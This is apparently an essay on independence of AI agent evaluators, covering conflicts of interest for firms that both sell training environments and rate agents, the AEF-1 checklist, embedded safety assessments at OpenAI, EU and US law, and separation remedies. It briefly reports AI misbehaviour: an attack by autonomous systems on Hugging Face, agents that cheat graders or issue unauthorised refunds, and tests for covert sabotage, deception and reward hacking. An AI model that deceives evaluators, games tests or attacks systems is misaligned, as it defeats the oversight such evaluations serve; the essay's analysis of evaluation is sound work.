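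Separation was much weaker for Boeing's 737 MAX, because the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees approve parts of the aircraft's design on its behalf. These employees had far better access to the product than TÜV Rheinland had. But *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding employees with this role reported undue pressure. The report also found that the regulator lacked important information about the flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

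### What agent testing lacks

An accreditor could already examine much of an AI evaluator's business, including its owners, its contracts and how it pays its staff. Examining the tests would be harder, because agent testing does not yet have several things that product testing relies on.

A water laboratory can prove its competence because somebody knows how much lead is in the sample. The underlying principle, which NIST calls metrological traceability, is that a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects a measurement to a reference. Agent safety has no standard unit, but the 2026 inspection standard allows for properties that cannot be traced to standard units. For these, NATA explains, inspectors can use certified reference materials from a competent producer, or agreed methods that they have checked by comparison.

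A reference agent could be an open model with fixed weights that its makers have deliberately trained to issue some refunds without consent. An accreditor could send it to several evaluators and see which ones detect this behavior. However, the agent has no single true rate of such refunds. It might issue them in 12% of conversations at one simulated shop and 3% at another, and both figures could be correct.

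Reference tasks would be easier to make, and some already exist. Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic have made tasks that are impossible to complete without cheating, so if an evaluator reports any passes on them, its grader rewards cheating. These tasks detect only one kind of error, so a grader that scores them correctly could still miss many unsafe actions.

Evaluators also have no agreed way to state their measurement error. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the 115 retail tasks in *τ-bench*. If those tasks are a random sample of everything the shop might ask of an agent, the standard error is

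√(0.61 × 0.39/115) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 52 to 70%. Two equally good evaluators that each wrote 115 such tasks would differ by more than six points about a third of the time. An accreditor that saw a difference of that size could not tell whether either of them had done anything wrong.

Detecting rare failures requires much larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that an agent leaks data in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 conversations with no leaks. Even then, the result would apply only to conversations like those in the test.

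This calculation leaves out errors from the evaluator's own setup. When Mercor and SkyRL repaired faulty tools and added a few aids, the same untrained model's score rose by six points. A water laboratory would treat such a change as recalibrating its equipment and check its earlier results. Agent evaluators have no shared rule for how much the surrounding software should help an agent, so two evaluators can run the same tasks on the same model and report different scores, each of them defensible.

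Product certification depends on customers receiving the product that the laboratory tested. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier's agreement must require its client to ensure that products still in production continue to meet the requirements, and to report relevant changes without delay. A developer can change an agent's weights, instructions or safety filters at any time, and the business that uses the agent can give it new tools or a different refund policy. By the time of a yearly surveillance check, the agent in use might no longer be the one that was tested.

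A switch like PIP's would be easier to detect in software than in silicone gel, because anyone who has a model's file can compute a short digital fingerprint to check whether the file matches the tested version. But businesses usually reach commercial agents over the internet and never see the file, so someone with access to the developer's servers would have to do the checking.

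## Independence rules for AI evaluators

Someone must have access to the developer's internal systems to check that the agent in use is the one an evaluator tested. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organizations do some of this work. AI evaluators have begun to write rules about who is independent enough to do it, and governments have enacted a few. Most of these rules deal with ownership, control and employment. Mercor and Surge AI raise a different problem, because they sell training material to developers that neither own nor run them.

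Independence rules differ in how they would treat the evaluator from the credit rating example, which charged a developer $0.3 million for a rating and had a $4 million training contract at stake. Some rules would stop it from rating that developer's agent, while others would allow the rating but require it to disclose the contract to readers.

### AEF-1

Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used the checklist in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report.

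One clause requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Another requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. This leads to specific questions, such as whether a competitor of the developer owns shares in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

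The control clause would not stop the evaluator with the $4 million contract. A customer does not normally control its supplier, although one that provided most of the supplier's revenue might come close. A sale worth more than ten times the rating fee is plainly a potential conflict, so the disclosure clause should make the evaluator reveal the contract, provided the evaluator recognizes it as a potential conflict.

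Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's specific questions miss too much. The employment question is in the present tense, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" a week after leaving the developer or while considering a job offer from it. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

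Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of the people who assessed Anthropic for METR before the company went public was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "no" for simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.

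The first example is less damaging than it looks because METR disclosed the job talks in its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, even though the checklist had no place for this information. The assessment also found that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. That finding was hardly favorable to the company, since it alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. A softer report might have been possible, but readers had the information they needed to be suspicious. The GPT-4o case is closer to self-review because the researcher had contributed to OpenAI's safety documentation for the model.

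AEF-1's control clause covers only the company whose system the evaluator is testing. A competitor could therefore control the evaluator without breaching that clause, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. The US auditing rules have the same gap and would let a vendor with one large customer rate all of that customer's rivals. Two American heart associations that write treatment guidelines have a stricter policy. A panel member with ties to a company whose drug competes with the one being considered may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations that affect it.

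Bak-Coleman illustrates several other gaps with a hypothetical company founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves and sets up an evaluation organization. The siblings had asked their father to invest in the company, and his charity funds the new organization. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman argues that none of the checklist's specific questions cover these conflicts. The general duty to disclose would still apply, and an honest evaluator would be very unlikely to overlook all of them. The criticism is most persuasive for evaluators who want to disclose as little as possible, for whom a checklist matters most.

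### Funding and staff ties

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), is about the financial and career ties between AI companies and evaluators. Many of the Forum's twelve member organizations depend on charities funded by billionaires, some of whom also invest in AI companies. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

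After that post, people involved with the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1 as their answer. The answer is only partial, because Bak-Coleman argues in a later post that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Neither post shows that a donor or a former employer changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says that the argument is about structure and public trust, not individual intentions. Accountants would call this a concern about independence in appearance. A donor whose wealth depends partly on AI companies puts less pressure on an evaluator than a training customer does, because the customer knows how its agent scored and can cancel the next order, while the donor might never read the evaluation.

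METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a test for appearances. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. They then consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the result materially less if METR published all of this. This test would catch recent jobs and pending offers, which AEF-1's employment question does not cover. Its weakness is that METR's own staff must imagine an outsider's reaction, and someone who has worked alongside former OpenAI employees for years may find such a background unremarkable.

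METR's test also applies to the people who work on an assessment. They might all pass it even if the whole organization depended on a training contract, so a dual-role firm that copied the test would need to apply it to its sales as well.

### The Forum's stricter conditions for embedded evaluators

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, proposes rules for embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to a developer's training and deployment work. It calls for evaluators that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no "other significant commercial business with them" and that accept no payment contingent on their findings. The condition on other business would directly cover sales of training. The signatories include physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of Transluce and a member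 of METR's policy staff, all in a personal capacity.

The wording covers business with any frontier AI company, not only the one being evaluated. Read literally, it would bar a vendor that sells environments to Anthropic from embedding staff at OpenAI, so a vendor could no longer rate its best customer's rivals. Mercor, Surge AI and Patronus AI could not be embedded evaluators anywhere unless their sales to the leading developers became insignificant.

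Much depends on what "significant" means. The $4 million contract would be 40% of annual revenue for an evaluator with sales of $10 million, but about 0.3% for Mercor at its early-2026 rate of sales. A test based on the evaluator's total revenue would be most lenient toward the largest vendors. It would also have missed the Houston partners' dependence on Enron. Comparing the contract with the fee for the evaluation, as the EU's cap on auditors does, would work better here.

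The letter also has no force of its own. It is a public appeal to developers, who decide whom to let in.

### The assessments at OpenAI

Anthropic said it would bring in embedded evaluators after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

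On November 16, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement's description of the assessors' work and access.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | The public, in two reports, after redaction |
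| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire's researchers, using the company's own platform | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its attempts and monitoring records | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning | The public, for released models only, and a board committee in full |

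Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually complete list of terms. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

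Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see the findings withheld from the public.

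Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

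This kind of access could be more useful for detecting leakage than any of the disclosure rules. OpenAI's announcement lists training data and evaluation data among what assessors may receive, depending on what an assessment needs. An assessor with both could check whether an agent had practiced in Mercor's or Surge's environments and compare those tasks with the ones in the vendor's public test, which an outside reader of a leaderboard can't do. However, none of the four assessments is meant to detect leakage, and OpenAI might consider the names of its suppliers confidential. If so, Apollo and Transluce could say only that a redaction had affected their conclusions.

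### Access as a reason to be lenient

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details. If Transluce's first report is very critical, OpenAI could offer less access the next time. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this risk. To address it, the Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but neither measure would oblige a developer to invite an evaluator back.

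Critics also doubt that the access is good enough. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee who is not on an approved list.

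Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and so knew how such work is done, but also had a dispute with the company. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

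In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

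The public found out within weeks of the announcement. Apollo Research had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of September, had warned beforehand that the assessments might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight. An evaluator that also had a $4 million training contract to protect would have had much more reason to stay quiet.

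Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But when the problem is an agent's behavior, the delay can make the report misleading, just as training on the evaluator's grader can, because OpenAI might train the agent only until it passes the tests it failed.

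An assessor could withhold some test failures from the developer to check whether retraining fixes the underlying behavior. Suppose an agent fails 12 tests, the assessor tells OpenAI about only six of them, and the agent passes those six after retraining. If it still fails five of the other six, OpenAI has mostly trained it to pass the reported tests without fixing the behavior. If it passes the other six too, the repair was probably more general. The assessor would have to disclose the withheld failures afterward, and this method would be unsuitable for anything too dangerous to leave unfixed for a few weeks.

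### Goodfire's position

Goodfire has the most complicated relationships of the four. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, appointed it as an assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman uses this case as the main example of AEF-1's gap on competitors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment for that reason alone. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

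An investor in Goodfire could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI, or from what Goodfire's staff learn about OpenAI's training methods. Scale AI lost customers over a concern similar to the second after Meta bought a stake in it. OpenAI evidently thought the risk was acceptable, and it had good reason to consider the matter carefully because its own confidential information was at risk. Readers of Goodfire's published findings have less protection.

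Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire knows that another offer could follow, and AEF-1's questions about ownership and present employment would not cover a possible sale.

OpenAI describes the main objective of the work Goodfire will do there as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment," with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience. Mowshowitz comments that this looks a lot like contract work. Hiring specialists to find faults in a training run is legitimate and may make OpenAI's models safer. But if Goodfire later publishes a favorable assessment of the same model, it will be judging a product it helped to repair, much as a dual-role firm does when it certifies an agent it trained.

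European accreditors would allow a certifier to diagnose a fault as long as it did not recommend the solution. Debugging normally involves doing both, so by that standard Goodfire's work belongs with OpenAI's internal safety work, while METR's assessment of OpenAI is closer to an outside inspection. Listing Goodfire and METR together as embedded assessors makes it hard for the public to tell the difference.

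OpenAI's protocols include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Disclosure would help with Anthropic's stake. A cooling-off period could help with staff who want to move between an assessor and OpenAI, but it does little to prevent self-review by a company that is still working on the model.

### European and American law

European law comes closest to prohibiting the dual role. Article 31 of the EU's AI Act governs notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk AI systems before companies may sell them. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system and of the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity, particularly consultancy, that could conflict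 with their independence.

A firm that sold environments for training a high-risk system would have great difficulty meeting Article 31's conditions. It could argue, as it could under ISO/IEC 17065, that it had only sold a tool, but it would still have to explain why a $4 million contract with the provider did not conflict with its independence. Article 31 is stricter than AEF-1 in this respect, because disclosing the contract would not be enough.

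The EU AI Act's independence rule for notified bodies covers few of the agents on today's leaderboards. The law lets providers of many high-risk systems assess them internally, and an agent that writes legal memos or answers customers' refund questions is often not high-risk. Mercor and Surge can therefore keep ranking such agents without becoming notified bodies.

The EU has a separate regime for the large general-purpose models on which agents run. Developers that sign its voluntary Code of Practice agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be, and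 *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results. If "independent" means only that the developer does not own the evaluator, most dual-role firms would qualify.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

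Mandatory audits make a good definition of independence more urgent. A developer that hires a friendly evaluator for a voluntary audit gains some good publicity, but if the audit is mandatory, the developer also satisfies a legal duty. Evaluators that developers reject as too strict may then go out of business. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people." The center belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so it is not opposed to outside assessment in general.

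Some US proposals would have a government license private organizations to verify AI developers' safety practices. An early example is California's SB 813, introduced in 2025. The state could revoke the license of a verifier that hid a training contract. Developers might still be able to choose the most lenient licensed verifier, much as bond issuers could choose among officially recognized rating agencies.

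The rules now in use or enacted differ widely in how they would treat the evaluator with the $4 million contract.

| Rule | Where it applies | Would it stop or reveal the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluations whose authors choose to follow it | It would reveal the contract if the evaluator recognized it as a potential conflict, but would not stop the rating |
| METR's conflict-of-interest test | METR's risk assessments | It would catch a staff member's personal interest, but might miss a contract held by the whole organization |
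| Terms of Transluce's pilot | One assessment at OpenAI | They rule out payment for the pilot, and Transluce will report its conditions under AEF-1 |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems | It would very probably stop the evaluator |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the largest general-purpose models that have signed it | It would stop the evaluator only if "independent" rules out large commercial ties |
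| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with audits from 2028 | It would stop the evaluator only if the required independence extends to other sales |

None of these rules would apply to Mercor's or Surge's public leaderboards today, because neither firm claims to carry out an AEF-1 evaluation or a legally required audit. A developer can therefore advertise a high score from its own supplier without triggering any of the rules.

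### Levels of independence and outside funding

Developers tend to describe outside assessment as a supplement to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, writes that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims and add "robust methodological independence." OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons, including protection against blind spots. A firm that sells training environments to a developer could provide methodological independence when testing skills its catalog doesn't cover, but it would still have a financial reason to assess that developer leniently.

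Brundage and colleagues propose a more gradual approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves a time-limited audit of one system, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The independence requirements also rise with the level. Auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest at level one, and by level three someone other than the audited company must pay them.

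Level one would require disclosure of the $4 million contract to readers. Outside payment at level three would remove the $0.3 million fee from the developer's control, but it alone would not address the contract, which is more than 90% of the money at stake. A level meant to cover dual-role firms would therefore need to limit other sales as well as change the source of payment.

The Federation of American Scientists wants a new institution to take on several of these tasks. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on evaluators the companies select. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but that experiment also used random assignment and re-checks, so funding and accreditation alone might achieve less. An accreditor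 could also make evaluators list their training customers, just as the US laboratory program makes laboratories list their owners.

### Private certificates for agents

Businesses that want assurance about a particular agent can already use AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes. Outside auditors check companies against the standard, and AIUC arranges insurance for agents that meet it. Dattani, the METR board member, is one of AIUC's founders and signed the Forum's letter on embedded evaluators.

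Separating the auditor from the standard's author is better than letting a vendor write the test, run it and publish the score. The standard's author could still overlook some risks, and every auditor that followed the standard closely would overlook them too. Insurance gives the insurer a financial interest in accurate certification, since it loses money when a certified agent causes an expensive accident. The insurer has less reason to look for harm that nobody can trace to the agent or that the policy doesn't cover. AIUC also benefits when more companies seek certificates, and companies will be less willing to seek them if the standard is hard to meet.

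Training conflicts are especially hard to detect at this stage. A company that seeks a certificate for its customer service agent has often built it on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The company can tell the auditor who supplied its software and who advised it, but it usually does not know which training environments the model's developer bought. Suppose the auditor hires Surge AI to test the agent for unjustified refunds. The company, the auditor and Surge could all truthfully declare that Surge had never sold the company anything, even if the model's developer had trained it for customer service in a Surge environment. To prevent this, the developer would have to disclose its training suppliers, or Surge would have to disclose its customers.

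## Which separations address which conflict

Requiring Surge to disclose its customers would be one of the mildest remedies for a dual-role firm. The strictest would bar any company from both selling training environments and rating agents. We can compare the options using an invented firm, Larkfield.

Larkfield sells simulated online shops, with tasks and graders, to developers A, B and C for $4 million a year each. Every quarter it also publishes safety ratings of six customer support agents, three from its customers and three from developers D, E and F, which buy nothing from it. A rating is the share of risky conversations in which the agent does something unsafe, such as issuing a refund without consent. Larkfield pays for the tests itself.

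Suppose that in real use all six agents act unsafely in 10% of risky conversations. Larkfield's grader catches nine in ten of these actions when an agent has never trained with it, so D, E and F each get a rating of 9%. Its customers' agents do better for three reasons. They have practiced on close relatives of 40% of the test scenarios and behave safely in all of those. In the other 60%, the grader catches only half of their unsafe actions, because training has removed many of the kinds it can detect. Finally, Larkfield's testers want the contracts renewed and excuse one in five of the failures that the grader catches. The published rating for A, B and C is therefore

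10% × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4%

| Routes closed | Rating of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Money | 3.0% |
| Test material | 4.0% |
| Grading | 4.3% |
| Test material and grading | 7.2% |
| All three | 9.0% |

Because the effects multiply, the customers' agents still look at least twice as safe as equally unsafe rival agents when any one route is closed. These figures are invented, and real distortions could be much smaller.

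### Disclosure beside each score

Larkfield could print next to A's rating that A buys training environments from Larkfield, that 40% of the scenarios resemble ones Larkfield sold to A, and that A may contest results before publication. The rating would still be 2.4%, so disclosure alone doesn't close any of the routes by which the conflicts affect the rating.

Some AI tests already include disclosures of this kind. *IBIB* (2026), which ranks eleven AI systems for businesses, discloses that its authors all work for a company that competes with several of the systems' sellers. It also acknowledges that readers cannot check results based on private test material. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, discloses a possible bias towards failing the models. Its author might sell advice on clinical AI, planned to continue the project if the models failed,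 and had raised the pass mark, which made failure more likely.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does lower readers' trust. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) asked economists and members of the US public how much they believed various research findings, then told them about a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. The size of a payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee cut it by 44%. Trust fell by 52% when a company that supplied the data had kept the right to review the results. A's right to contest its rating might therefore worry readers more than the size of its contract. But readers who trust a number less still don't know how to correct it. They would have to nearly quadruple A's 2.4% to compare it fairly with D's 9%.

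Disclosure can also make advice worse, as it did when Cain and colleagues had advisers help people guess the value of jars of coins. According to Cain's dissertation, advisers who were paid more when people guessed high gave advice $3.32 above their private estimates when they didn't disclose this and more than $7 above when they did. People who were told about the conflict discounted the advice by about $4 more than people with unconflicted advisers did, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher. Their guesses were less accurate than those of people who weren't told about their advisers' conflict.

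In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) also found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, this time in an experiment on guessing house prices. Sah later repeated the experiment and got the same result. In both studies, the people they advised ended up with less money.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes another experiment, in which advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries because they would gain from it. Disclosing this interest raised the share of people who followed the bad advice from 52% to 81%, even though people trusted the advice less. Refusing apparently felt like accusing the adviser. This pressure eased when people could decide in private, so it probably matters little to a shop that reads ratings on a website. The greater danger for Larkfield is that its testers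 would excuse more failures because readers had been warned about the conflict of interest.

In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect or when clients could punish them. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) replies that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Larkfield's ratings are closer to the coin-jar experiments, because a tester can defend almost any excused failure as a judgment call. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But Larkfield's paying clients are the developers it rates, and competing for them would not make it stricter.

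Larkfield could evade a disclosure rule with vague wording, such as "we work with leading labs," or by selling through a reseller. The best outside check would be for developers to publish lists of their training suppliers too, so that anyone could compare them with Larkfield's disclosures.

### Operational separation

Under operational separation, Larkfield would remain one company but give the rating business its own staff, managers, data and pay. Testers would no longer earn more when A renewed its contract. If the testers also wrote their own scenarios and graders, the other two routes would narrow as well.

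Testers have to see what the training staff sell to tell which of their own scenarios resemble it, but they may then copy it without meaning to. Larkfield could have an outsider compare the two collections and report only how much they overlap.

Larkfield's owners would still profit from both businesses and appoint the head of ratings. Staff could move between the two businesses, and both might use the same software for their simulated shops. An outsider could verify little of this unless Larkfield let them inspect its pay rules and records of who opened which files.

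In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that "organizational separation or professional credentials are sufficient protection." They offer no measurements from AI firms. The closest evidence is that the Indian rating agencies favored their consulting clients even though separate subsidiaries did the consulting.

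### Custody of the tests

A custodian, such as a university or a government laboratory, could hold the test scenarios and the grader and run the tests. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes a precedent at NIST, which tests face recognition systems on data that it withholds from vendors, often even after the test ends. The paper recommends keeping a test's content secret while publishing its design, including what the test measures and the evidence that it measures this.

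Custody prevents Larkfield's sales staff from copying test scenarios into a product. It is less effective if Larkfield wrote the scenarios and the grader, because its writers will remember the scenarios and the grader will have the same blind spots. The custodian would have to commission both from people who had not worked on the training material. The rating of A, B and C would then rise to 7.2%, and to 9% if the custodian also decided the unclear cases. With both changes, Larkfield would contribute little except its name and money, but it could still influence the result if it chose the custodian and could replace it.

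Test scenarios can also leak to developers while the test is running. *AusClinBench* turned off data collection for most of the models it tested, but three ran through a subscription without that setting, so the secret questions went to the developer unprotected.

An outsider can check custody of the test scenarios without seeing a live test. The custodian publishes a digital fingerprint of the sealed scenarios before testing and releases the scenarios when it retires them. Anyone can then confirm that the released scenarios match the fingerprint and compare them with what Larkfield was selling at the time.

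### No rating of training customers

Larkfield could instead stop rating A, B and C, much as US rules bar audit firms from selling certain services to companies they audit. It would still rate D, E and F, which pay it nothing and whose agents presumably have not trained in its shops. Readers would lose half of the comparison, and Larkfield could still be harsh on its customers' rivals. If its testers counted every doubtful case as a failure, D's rating might rise from 9% to 11%, and A could quote that figure in its advertising.

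The rule would have to cover recent customers as well as current ones. A fixed waiting period, like the two years that apply to some certifiers, would not be enough if A kept reusing the tasks it had bought. A better rule would bar the rating for as long as those tasks, or the output of models trained on them, were used to train the agent.

Larkfield could get around the rule by publishing a generous rating first and selling A the training afterward. Comparing its customer list with developers' supplier lists would reveal this only after the sale.

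### No rating in a domain where the firm sells training

A broader rule would bar Larkfield from rating any customer support agent while it sold customer support environments. This would cover agents that had trained in Larkfield's shops even if their developers had bought nothing from the firm. Larkfield could still rate coding agents, but A would still be paying it $4 million a year, so a Larkfield rating of A's coding agent would remain suspect unless the firm also stopped rating its customers.

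This rule works only if training in one domain has little effect on ratings in another. Xi and colleagues' experiment supports that assumption, but Surge's and Mercor's models improved on unrelated tests, which counts against it. An outsider could settle the question for Larkfield by training an open model on Larkfield's support tasks and checking whether the model's coding rating changed.

Larkfield could most easily evade the separation by defining domains narrowly, for example by selling training for online shops and rating agents that handle hotel bookings. Its catalog and list of ratings would both normally be public, so outsiders could at least see how it had divided the domains.

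### Structural separation

Structural separation would bar Larkfield and any company under common ownership with it from running both the training and rating businesses. Its owners would have to sell or close one. The rating company would then earn nothing from training, although it might still depend on developers for fees or access.

The test material and grading routes would take longer to close. The day after the sale, the rating company would still have its old scenarios, grader and staff, and A, B and C would still have their old agents. The ratings would become more accurate only after new people had written new tests. The two companies could also undo much of the separation with a long contract under which the rating company rented its simulated shops from its former partner. Still, ownership and large contracts often appear in public registers and audited accounts, so outsiders can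 check them more easily than barriers between departments.

| Separation | Test material | Grading | Money | Main way around it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure beside each score | Open | Open | Open | Vague wording, sales through resellers | Compare lists of customers and suppliers |
| Operational separation | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Shared owners, staff or software | Pay rules and access records, if the firm allows it |
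| Custody by someone else | Closed if new authors write the scenarios | Closed if new authors write the grader | Partly closed | The firm chooses the custodian | Compare retired scenarios with the fingerprint |
| No rating of training customers | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Open for customers' rivals | Selling after rating, sales through resellers | Compare lists of customers and suppliers |
| No rating in the same domain | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Open | Narrow definitions of a domain | Compare the catalog with the ratings |
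| Structural separation | Closes as new tests replace old ones | Closes as new graders replace old ones | Closed for training sales | Long contracts between the two companies | Ownership records and accounts |

### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Several other measures would let Larkfield keep both businesses. One deals with the leak that affected *AusClinBench*. An evaluator normally has to send its test to the developer's servers, because developers almost never hand over a model's weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe an alternative that uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The test has five steps:

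1. One party starts the enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it, and both parties check that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its test.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, as long as those parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

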